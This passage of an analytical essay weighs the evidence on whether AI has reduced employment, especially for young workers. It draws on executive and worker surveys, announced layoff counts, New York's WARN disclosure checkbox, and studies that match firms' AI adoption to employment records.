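Forecasts of hiring were somewhat more accurate. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of service firms planning to use AI expected in 2025 to hire fewer people. A year later, 15% of AI users said they had done so. Not hiring is easier than laying people off, and executives may find it easier to predict.

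The Census Bureau's surveys point the same way, though less clearly. In an early study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy*, about 5% of AI-using firms reported that AI had changed their employment, and the researchers expected this to rise to nearly 12% soon. Two years later, Bonney and colleagues found employment decreases at 2% of firms. The 5% and 12% figures include both increases and decreases, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2%, but nothing suggests that the expected rise in job losses happened.

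Executives do forecast some things well. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' predictions of their own firms' sales and employment closely matched what happened a year later. Firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in late 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

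But an executive who correctly predicts 3% growth in employment has not shown that they can predict AI's effect on it, and nobody can check that effect later. The expected loss of 1.2% is better read as what American executives were planning in late 2025 than as a forecast of employment in 2028. The executives have some control over whether the loss happens, and AI systems have improved a great deal since the survey.

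### What employers are in a position to know

An employer that closed a claims-processing team because software now handles the claims knows why it did so, without needing an exposure score or a comparison group. If AI had already led to large layoffs at many firms, the executives who ordered them would know, and some would say so in a confidential survey. The surveys are therefore good evidence that such layoffs were still uncommon when the executives answered, but much weaker evidence about junior posts that firms left unfilled.

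Executives may also have less reason to exaggerate in these surveys than in public statements, because investors don't see an individual firm's answers. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, checks their identity and doesn't pay them. This avoids a problem with paid online panels, where up to 80% of respondents can be people who falsely claim to belong to the target group. Over about ten years, the sales and employment growth reported in the Atlanta Fed's and the Bank of England's surveys has tracked official US and UK figures.

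The BTOS sample represents American employers of nearly every kind, including thousands of small firms that ADP's panel mostly leaves out. Allen considers it the best source for the share of businesses that use AI. But nine in ten of the businesses sampled don't answer, and firms with something to say about AI may be more or less willing to respond than others.

Employers can also say which work AI replaces, and their answers may differ from what exposure scores suggest. Baslandze and colleagues sorted the finance chiefs' descriptions by occupation and counted how often they described AI as replacing work and how often as enhancing it. The ratio of replacement to enhancement was 2.0 for office and administrative support, 0.8 for business and financial jobs such as accounting, and 0.6 for computer jobs. Software developers and office clerks both rank high on exposure, but the finance chiefs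 saw AI mainly as helping developers and replacing clerks. They were describing whole occupations, though, and an AI tool that helps a senior developer may also be the reason the firm doesn't hire a junior one.

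## What workers and layoff announcements say

Some workers aren't sure how AI has affected their own jobs, even though that sounds easier to judge than its effect on a whole firm, which executives have to assess. Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults online between 30 July and 4 August 2026. One question asked whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". About 3% said yes. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, such as AI compliance specialist, and about 9% had received a promotion that they thought was related to AI. Between 3% and 4% weren't sure, about as many as reported losing a job.

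Twice as many workers in the poll reported gaining a job from AI as losing one, but the difference doesn't measure AI's net effect on employment. A bank employee who moves from ordinary compliance to AI compliance would report a new kind of job, even though the number of people employed hasn't changed. The poll also missed some people who lost a job to AI.

### Who the poll leaves out

YouGov surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work. Including them probably wouldn't change the 3% figure much. The unemployment rate was 4.1% when the survey began, so even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their last job to AI, counting them would raise the figure only to about 4%. That calculation leaves out people who had given up looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking at the time.

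A bigger problem is that a question about lost jobs doesn't count people who were never hired. A graduate who has applied for 80 analyst jobs without success and now works in a café would correctly answer no if asked whether they had lost a job to AI. Whoever answers it, the question can't detect the drop in hiring that the payroll and wage records show.

YouGov chose the sample to resemble employed Americans in age, gender, race, education and other characteristics. But the respondents had all volunteered for an online panel, and Dixon acknowledges that their experiences with AI may not be typical.

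### How errors distort a rare answer

Three percent of 1,250 is about 38 people. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is

2 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,250) ≈ 0.01, or one percentage point

Sampling error alone would therefore put the true share between about 2% and 4%. Wrong answers could matter more. If AI had really displaced 1% of these workers, and 2% of the other 99% wrongly said yes, the poll would show

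0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

About 25 of the 38 people who said yes would then be mistaken. A 2% error rate would hardly matter for a common experience. If half of all workers had used a chatbot and 2% of the rest wrongly said they had, the poll would show 51% instead of 50%. When an experience is rare, nearly everyone is in the group that can wrongly say yes, so even a small error rate can produce more false cases than true ones.

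Some wrong answers come from careless clicking, but people can also be sincerely mistaken about why they lost a job. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, cite a government survey in which 16% of workers lost a job within a year. The share who lose at least one job over three and a half years must be considerably higher. If it were 30%, and one in fifteen of those people wrongly blamed AI, their mistakes alone would produce the 2%.

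Workers can also fail to notice that AI was the cause. An employer may call a layoff a reorganization and never mention the software that made it possible. If AI had displaced 5% of workers and only three in five of them knew it, the poll would again show 3%. The result fits a true figure of 1% about as well as one of 5%. It is evidence against a figure like 20%, because most of the displaced workers would then have to be unaware that AI was the reason. Asking people who say yes which tasks AI took over would help identify mistaken answers.

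### Fear, expectation and experience

Far more workers expect to lose a job to AI than say they have lost one. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, asking how likely they thought they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

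Individual answers vary widely around these averages. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the risk below 5%, while a tenth of users put it above 50%.

Hartley and colleagues call these answers fears, but respondents were asked what they expected. A parent with a large mortgage may fear a 5% risk of losing their job more than someone a year from retirement fears a 50% risk. Neither a fear nor an expectation is evidence that anyone has lost a job to AI.

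The expectations also look too high. Workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024 put their risk of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13% on average, fairly close to the actual rate of 16%. A risk of 13% a year comes to about 24% over two years, so a 20% risk from AI alone would be most of the total. Workers may have become more pessimistic since 2024, but people probably also give a higher number when asked about one danger alone than when they have to divide their total risk among all its causes.

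Among people who use AI at work, heavier users see a greater risk. Those who use it ten more hours a week put the risk 3.2 percentage points higher on average, after adjusting for age, education, gender, race and broad occupation. That's a modest difference, since the median user spends only five hours a week with AI. Users whose estimate of the risk was above the median were more likely than those below it to use AI for programming (17% compared with 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% compared with 49%).

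Hartley and colleagues think people learn how much of their job AI can do by using it. A programmer who watches it write working code sees it do a central part of the job, while a manager who uses it to polish emails just finishes them sooner. This is plausible, but causation could also run the other way. Workers who already feel insecure may use AI more to keep up, and struggling firms may push their staff to use it.

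Hartley and colleagues also conclude that the fears "are not borne out", because they found no significant rise in job losses in exposed occupations. That conclusion is premature, since their layoff data end in November 2025 and a two-year expectation from March 2026 runs until March 2028. Their estimate also doesn't rule out a sizable effect. In an occupation with AI use 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers who move from a job into unemployment each month could be up to 0.37 percentage points higher, compared with a normal rate of about 1.1%. Hartley and colleagues do say they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their experience with AI.

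### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Public announcements offer a count of layoffs that doesn't depend on workers' guesses. The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. CME Group's *US*, a short guide to the series, describes it as based on mass layoff data from state labor departments. Each monthly total comes from a few hundred layoff plans, and October 2025 had nearly 450, according to the *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

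The company has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Employers cited AI for 12,742 cuts in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons for US Job Cuts* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports 142,393 such cuts in 2026 through the end of November. The table shows how unevenly these cuts were spread over the year. Some rows are differences between the company's published cumulative totals.

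| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **January to November** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

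The June figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), the July figures from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and the November AI count from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief from 中财网.

Announced job cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, though AI systems did not get worse at office work. Because each monthly total reflects so few layoff plans, a handful of large employers can determine it, and one month's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

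In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. This plan probably accounts for most of both figures, and perhaps most of November's AI total.

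An announced cut is also a plan, which Procter & Gamble has four years to carry out and could change. CME Group warns that the series doesn't separate immediate cuts from distant ones, or layoffs from jobs that disappear as people leave. A multinational may also announce one worldwide number without saying how many of the jobs are American. But the count leaves out jobs that firms eliminate a few at a time.

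### Announced cuts compared with all layoffs

Announced cuts are only a small part of American job losses. At Hartley and colleagues' rate of 1.1% a month, roughly 1.8 million of about 160 million employed people move from a job into unemployment each month. Some of them quit, but the figure is in the same range as the 1.5 to 2 million monthly layoffs and discharges that JOLTS, the official job turnover survey, has typically recorded in recent years.

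In the first eleven months of 2026, employers announced an average of about 63,000 cuts a month and cited AI for about 13,000 of them. Those AI cuts were 0.7% of the 1.8 million layoffs a month, and about 2% in May, the record month. The 21% in the table is AI's share of the cuts on Challenger's list, which omits more than 95% of job losses. A restaurant that closes or a builder that lets six people go, for example, doesn't usually announce the cuts publicly.

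The announcements also show far fewer job losses to AI than Dixon's poll. If the poll's 3% held for all employed Americans, 4.8 million people would have lost a job to AI since 2023. By the end of July 2026, just before the poll, employers had cited AI for about 185,000 cuts, roughly 1/26 of that number. Some of the difference could come from unannounced layoffs at small firms and from employers who don't mention AI. But the difference is so large that many of the poll's 38 yes answers were probably mistaken.

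Economists at Goldman Sachs also count layoffs attributed to AI, and found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000. The similarity suggests that the announced layoffs were added up correctly, but not that AI was the real reason for them, because both counts rely on what companies announce.

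Goldman also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs. Lichtenberg points out that this figure isn't comparable with the layoff count, so the two can't show whether AI has created more work than it has destroyed. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its usual trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

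### Why a firm might credit AI or keep quiet

Jed Kolko, who wrote the Brookings review, advises caution about research that relies on companies' own statements. A chief executive may prefer to blame AI than admit to overhiring. Kolko says firms also face a more general pressure, because investors and others keep asking how AI will make them more efficient. This gives firms a reason to credit AI with decisions they would have made anyway. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the IT companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned AI and labor together when discussing their third-quarter results.

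Investors can greatly reward companies for embracing AI. Shares in the shoemaker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear into AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). This is an extreme case, and Allbirds was announcing a change of business rather than layoffs. But a company that has to announce cuts anyway can easily see that investors would prefer AI as the explanation.

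A firm can also truthfully name AI as the reason for a layoff when AI has taken over none of the work. CBS News reports that some technology firms are moving money from staff to AI. Andy Challenger, the outplacement company's chief revenue officer, argues that the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI takes over the work. If a software company dismisses 500 recruiters to pay for computer chips, AI spending has cost them their jobs, but AI hasn't displaced them, since no software does their recruiting. The outplacement company's count of layoffs attributed to AI doesn't separate the two cases.

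Other pressures lead firms to say nothing about AI. A WIRED report quoted in Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* says that admitting AI has replaced people can harm a company's reputation. Customers may object, and the remaining staff may wonder who is next. A company can therefore have good reason to promote AI to its shareholders but leave it out of its dismissal letters.

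### What New York's question has produced

New York State requires companies planning a large layoff to notify its Department of Labor under the WARN Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

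If AI or other automation had contributed to 5% of these companies' layoffs, and all had answered truthfully, about eight would have ticked the box. The probability that none would is

0.95¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,700

Even at 2%, it would be only about 4%. So either technology played a part in very few of these layoffs, or some companies that should have ticked the box didn't.

Challenger's figures make the second explanation hard to dismiss, because employers cited AI for nearly 5% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block among the large firms that have given AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. Any of them that filed in New York during the first year left the box empty. But the comparison with New York's filings isn't exact, because Challenger's 5% is a share of jobs. If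 a few very large employers announced most of the AI cuts, the share of companies citing AI would be much smaller. The first year also ended before employers announced a record number of AI cuts in May 2026.

The question also covers only some layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, explain that a layoff counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's staff. An office of 500 people could dismiss 100 without reaching either threshold. Employers must generally give 90 days' notice, but a firm that just stops replacing people who leave doesn't have to file.

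Ticking the box truthfully could also cost an employer money. Under New York's proposal, an employer whose mass layoff resulted from adopting AI would have to give the affected workers access to training, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. A company with several reasons for a layoff has little to gain from ticking the box and can usually defend leaving it empty, because whether software "contributed" is a matter of judgment. So I would treat the zero as weak evidence about AI and stronger evidence about how employers fill in the form.

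Other states are adopting similar rules. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law doesn't change the size thresholds or penalties, so small and gradual cuts will go unreported there too. In August, New York legislators and union leaders urged the governor to sign a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting the state's workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Such regular reports could include hiring that never happened, if the state asks about it.

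### When a stated reason is evidence

An employer's explanation for layoffs is better evidence when it is specific enough to check. For example, two insurers might each dismiss 200 people. One announces that it is "reshaping the organization for the age of AI" and cuts every department by 5%. The other announces that software now settles most windshield claims without a person, and dismisses only staff who used to handle them. Outsiders could check only the second explanation. If it is true, the software should have been in use before the cuts, the number of claims settled should not have dropped, and the firm should not be advertising for new claims handlers six months later.

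Human Resources Director makes a similar point about companies' AI plans: a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting. Procter & Gamble's announcement partly meets this standard. It identifies a part of the business, and 中财网 reports that the company intends to make the cuts through automation. But the plan runs to 2030, and supply chain automation may mean warehouse robots as much as generative AI. The announcement is good evidence of what the company intends, but it doesn't yet show that AI has done the work.

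The audience for the explanation also matters. A company that credits AI in front of investors may be telling them what they want to hear. A company that ticked New York's box could lose money and goodwill by admitting it, so even a few such admissions would be more convincing than thousands of job cuts attributed to AI in press releases.

Employment records can also test an employer's explanation for layoffs. If the second insurer's explanation is true, its claims department should have shrunk much more than its other departments, and more than claims departments at similar insurers that didn't buy the software. Challenger's list doesn't allow that comparison because it has no records of individual workers, and the ADP files don't because researchers receive them without the firms' names. The comparison requires data that show both which employers use AI and whom they employ.

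## Studies that match AI use to employment records

Several research teams have used surveys, job adverts or spending records to learn which firms use AI, then used employment records to compare those firms over time with firms that don't. Their results disagree too. A Danish study found that employers' support for AI made no difference to young people's jobs. In one American study, junior employment fell by 9% at firms that adopted AI, and in another it rose by 12%.

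Economists call the basic calculation difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change at adopters − change at non-adopters

Suppose two groups of firms each employed 1,000 junior staff in 2022. Two years later, the firms that adopted AI employ 940, a fall of 6%, and the others employ 1,020, a rise of 2%. The estimated effect of AI is −6 − 2 = −8 percentage points, or 80 fewer jobs. Subtracting the other firms' change avoids blaming AI for a recession that hit everyone, and measuring each group's change since 2022 avoids blaming it for differences that existed before it arrived.

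The calculation assumes that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate in earlier years. If the adopters were already growing faster in 2021, the estimate mixes AI's effect with whatever made them grow faster.

### Danish workplaces

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. The office invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey. Respondents reported whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to monthly national records of every job's hours, pay and occupation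 through December 2024.

About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Their total hours changed no differently from those of other workplaces after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2%. A loss confined to young people could still fall within that limit, since even the ADP gap would be only about 0.9% of all employment.

The share of young workers is a better test. Denmark has a youth decline like the American one, in software development, customer support, legal work and marketing. Across the exposed occupations, young people's share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%. But the share changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Even if every encouraging workplace had lost that much, the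 national effect would be

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. However, the calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at the other workplaces, where people also used them. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one at work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged use but offered no training or company chatbot. If job losses were proportional to these shares, the comparison would capture less than half of the effect at encouraging workplaces, and the same margin of error would allow chatbots to explain about 0.5 of the 0.6 points. That is the upper limit, and the best estimate is still zero. But the study is stronger evidence that employers' encouragement made no difference than that chatbots made none.

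Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users about 4% more. The registers also show that both gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed and have not grown since. A researcher with only survey data could mistake them for an effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect on users' earnings above 2%, and they find no effect even among people who say chatbots save them over an hour a day. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the limit at 1%.

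The comparison of individual users is weak evidence about displacement, because everyone in the survey sample still worked in an exposed occupation in June 2024. A clerk who lost her job in 2023 and left the field would not have been invited. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used the registers to follow everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. This group's hours also changed no differently where employers encouraged chatbots than where they did not.

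### Job adverts and résumés

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job adverts to identify which American firms had adopted generative AI. They searched almost 200 million adverts for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out jobs that involve building generative AI into the firm's own work. They count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such advert. By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this definition. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the data but had about 16% of the jobs.

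The employment data come from LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers, supplied by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Revelio rates each job's seniority from its title and the worker's history and age. Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It started to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break.

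A firm in trouble might cut juniors for reasons unrelated to AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger added a third comparison:

(juniors − seniors at adopters) − (juniors − seniors at non-adopters)

If a firm loses a big client and cuts both junior and senior employment by 10%, subtracting the senior change from the junior change gives zero, so the lost client doesn't affect the result. This comparison again showed a fall of about 9%. Junior employment at adopters also fell by roughly 7% more in occupations with high exposure scores than in those with low ones.

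As in the ADP files, the decline came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, fewer juniors left adopting firms than before, but hiring fell by much more. After 2023, tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' adverts for juniors, but not in those for senior staff. Headcounts can't capture this change in tasks, which fits a shift of junior work to AI.

The weak point is that firms choose whether to post these adverts. A firm that decides to employ fewer trainees and more specialists might advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan, and the third comparison would not correct for that. But Hosseini and Lichtinger rule out some simpler explanations. The result holds within industries, and they find no sign that junior employment at adopting firms is more sensitive to interest rates. Adopters also hadn't added juniors faster than other firms during the pandemic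 boom, so the result doesn't look like a correction after overhiring.

### Spending on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, where Kharazian and Stevens work, to identify firms that use AI. Ramp provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see their payments to AI vendors. The study matched 21,559 Ramp customers to Revelio's workforce records. It counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which the firm spent at least $100 on AI.

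The third of adopters that spent the most per employee had about 10% more staff over the next two years than the comparison group, and 12% more entry-level staff. Total headcount hardly changed for the other two thirds.

Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and 34% had venture capital backing, compared with under 10% of firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. This comparison is much fairer, but it doesn't account for why a firm adopts in a particular month. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same quarter. Among the heavy spenders, adopters already differed measurably from later adopters in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months tested.

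The small amounts spent on AI also make it doubtful that AI caused all of the growth. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and initially paid about $34 per employee a month for AI, or roughly $900 a month in total. By the eighteenth month, the estimated gain in headcount was 32%, or eight or nine people. AI may have helped these firms grow, but a new round of funding could easily pay for both the staff and the software. The gains were statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies.

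Kharazian and colleagues draw a more general conclusion than their data support. They say their results counter predictions of broad job loss, and they advise young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI. But the heavy spenders employed only about 5% of all the adopters' staff. At the other adopters, entry-level employment was about 2% lower than in the comparison group, with a margin of error from 5% lower to 2% higher. Entry-level workers' share of staff at these firms fell by half a percentage point, a small change but probably not due to chance, while managers' share rose.

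Headcount also leaves out freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's records to study firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces. According to Kharazian and colleagues, these firms took up AI more intensively after ChatGPT's release and cut their freelance spending, adding about three cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut.

### Why the results differ

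The table shows how differently the three studies define an adopter.

| Source of data on AI use | Who counts as an adopter | Comparison group | Young or junior employment at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish worker survey | Workplaces that encourage chatbots (43%) | Other workplaces with the same occupations | No detectable change in share |
| US job adverts | Firms that advertised for someone to build in generative AI (3.7%) | Firms that did not | −9% after six quarters |
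| US spending, top third | Adopters that spent most per employee (1,664 firms) | Similar spenders that adopted later | +12% on average over two years |
| US spending, other adopters | Adopters that spent less (3,969 firms) | Similar spenders that adopted later | −2%, could be chance |

The two American studies both use Revelio's records and the same two lowest seniority levels, so the employment data can't be why they disagree. But the firms that advertised for AI specialists were more than four times as large as the average firm in their sample, while the heavy spenders were mostly small and growing fast. Large companies may have stopped hiring trainees while start-ups that use AI took on more.

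Chance doesn't explain the Danish result either. If workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had lost 9% of their young workers relative to other workplaces, young people's share of jobs there would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the smallest drop the study can rule out. But encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. This difference is only part of an explanation, because some Danish employers also provided training and a company chatbot, and young people's share of jobs didn't change there.

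Each definition also counts some AI users as non-adopters. A law firm whose associates all use ChatGPT on their own accounts may never advertise for an AI specialist or pay an AI vendor. If a fifth of the supposed non-adopters in the first example used AI and lost juniors at the same rate as adopters, the estimate would shrink from −8 points to −6.4.

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Chandar and Klein Teeselink warn in *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) that studies of adopters struggle to separate AI's effect from firms' reasons for adopting it and from poor measurement. They also point to firms that change their hiring in anticipation of AI, and to effects that spread through the market to firms that don't use it.

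### Hiring freezes before AI arrives

Laying people off is costly, so a firm that expects AI to do its junior work in two years has a reason to stop hiring juniors now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this explanation because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, sooner than automation usually has an effect. They add that the decline may be temporary if firms have overestimated AI.

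Such freezes can hide AI's effect when adopters are compared with other firms. Suppose each group employs 1,000 juniors and would have grown to 1,020 without AI. If AI replaces 80 juniors at the adopters, and the non-adopters leave 80 posts unfilled because they expect AI to do the work soon, both groups end up with 940. The estimated effect is zero, although there are 160 fewer jobs than there would have been without AI.

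Only the 80 jobs at the adopters would count as displacement, but for a graduate looking for a job the result is the same.

One result in the American data limits this explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no significant difference in junior employment during the two years before a firm's first AI advert. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advert, and the decline reached 8% after eight quarters. If these firms were acting on expectations, they mostly did so after they had started to build AI into their work.

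### Jobs lost at rivals

AI can also reduce employment at firms that don't use it. If an accounting firm uses AI to lower its prices and takes clients from a competitor, the competitor needs fewer accountants. This is part of what economists call the "missing intercept" problem, in which a comparison between two groups can't show a change that affects both.

In the first example, AI did the work of 80 juniors at the adopters. Now suppose the adopters also win customers from their rivals, and some junior jobs move with those customers. The table starts from the 1,020 juniors that each group would have had without AI.

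| Jobs that move from rivals to adopters | Juniors at adopters | Juniors at rivals | Estimated effect | Jobs missing in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 1,020 | −8 points | 80 |
| 30 | 970 | 990 | −2 points | 80 |
| 40 | 980 | 980 | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 960 | +4 points | 80 |

The same 80 jobs disappear in every row. As more jobs move, the estimate shrinks to zero and then turns positive, so a study could report that AI adoption creates junior jobs even though it removed them.

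Brynjolfsson raised this objection to the Ramp study in a post quoted in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). He wrote that adopters may grow by taking market share from other firms, even while exposed occupations shrink across the economy. The study's comparison group of later adopters doesn't solve the problem, because those firms can also lose customers to early adopters.

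Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects are small in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied steadily made up about 20% of the country's total hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. They also reason that adopters can hurt their rivals only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, and they found no such change relative to other workplaces.

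This is convincing for total employment but less so for young people, whose share of jobs fell nationally. Workers' answers about their own pay can't show that someone else was never hired, and a rival can freeze hiring because of what it expects from AI without having lost any customers. Humlum and Vestergaard name such freezes, along with changes in the wider economy, as a possible cause of the decline among young people.

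### What matching can settle

Matched records can show whether firms that use AI have reduced junior employment more than similar firms that don't, which neither a survey nor a payroll file can show alone. American researchers have also begun to match official data. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links business surveys to tax records of wages and finds that exposed workers gained relative to others. But the surveys used so far date from 2022 and 2023, too early to provide much evidence about chatbots.

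Studies that match AI use to employment records can't measure how many jobs are missing from a whole country, so they are most useful alongside a national count. Denmark has both. Young people's share of jobs exposed to AI fell nationally, but whether employers encouraged chatbot use made no measurable difference. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that offices cut junior staff once management brings in AI. The fall could still be due to staff using chatbots without being asked, hiring freezes in expectation of AI, losses at rival firms, or causes unrelated to AI.

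## Whether AI caused the gap

An accurate count can show that fewer young people work in exposed jobs, but not why. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and AI is not the only thing that has changed office work since 2020. Borrowing became more expensive, many staff began working from home, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now graduating. Any of these could have reduced hiring of young people in these jobs.

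Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these rival causes by adding controls. Without controls, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for example accountants with warehouse laborers. To control for education, they compared occupations in which similar shares of workers have degrees. If the gap shrinks with this control, education or something related to it may explain part of the gap.

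The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths, from November 2022 to June 2026. A value of −0.18 means growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth.

| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 (95% interval) | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.18 (−0.25 to −0.11) | −0.19 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.18 (−0.26 to −0.10) | −0.17 |
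| Remote work | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.06) | −0.19 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.01) | −0.06 |
| All three | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.05 |

Only the education control makes a large difference. But a control can rule out another cause only if it measures that cause well, and the interest-rate control probably doesn't.

### Interest rates and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, argue that the rate rises are the most plausible explanation for the decline. They analyzed 238 million American job adverts and found that adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment fell later as a result, because firms had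 stopped replacing people who left.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. In the first ADP study, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with the data protections large companies want, came out two months later.

A general hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest group first. In an example from Iscenko and Curto Millet, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 22–25 group loses a quarter of its workers, while the older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

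This probably explains part of the early decline. But if hiring returned to normal after that year, the youngest band would stay a quarter smaller until the missing group turned 26, rather than keep shrinking. The ADP gap was still widening in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In these groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more similar in how much they depend on new hires, so a general freeze should affect both about equally.

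*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), reports a similar sequence in unemployment insurance records. They estimated the share of workers claiming benefits each month for 22 broad occupation groups in each state. That share is usually much lower in occupations exposed to AI, but the difference narrowed from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. ChatGPT's release had no significant additional effect when they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the interest rate, but appeared to have a large one when they did not.

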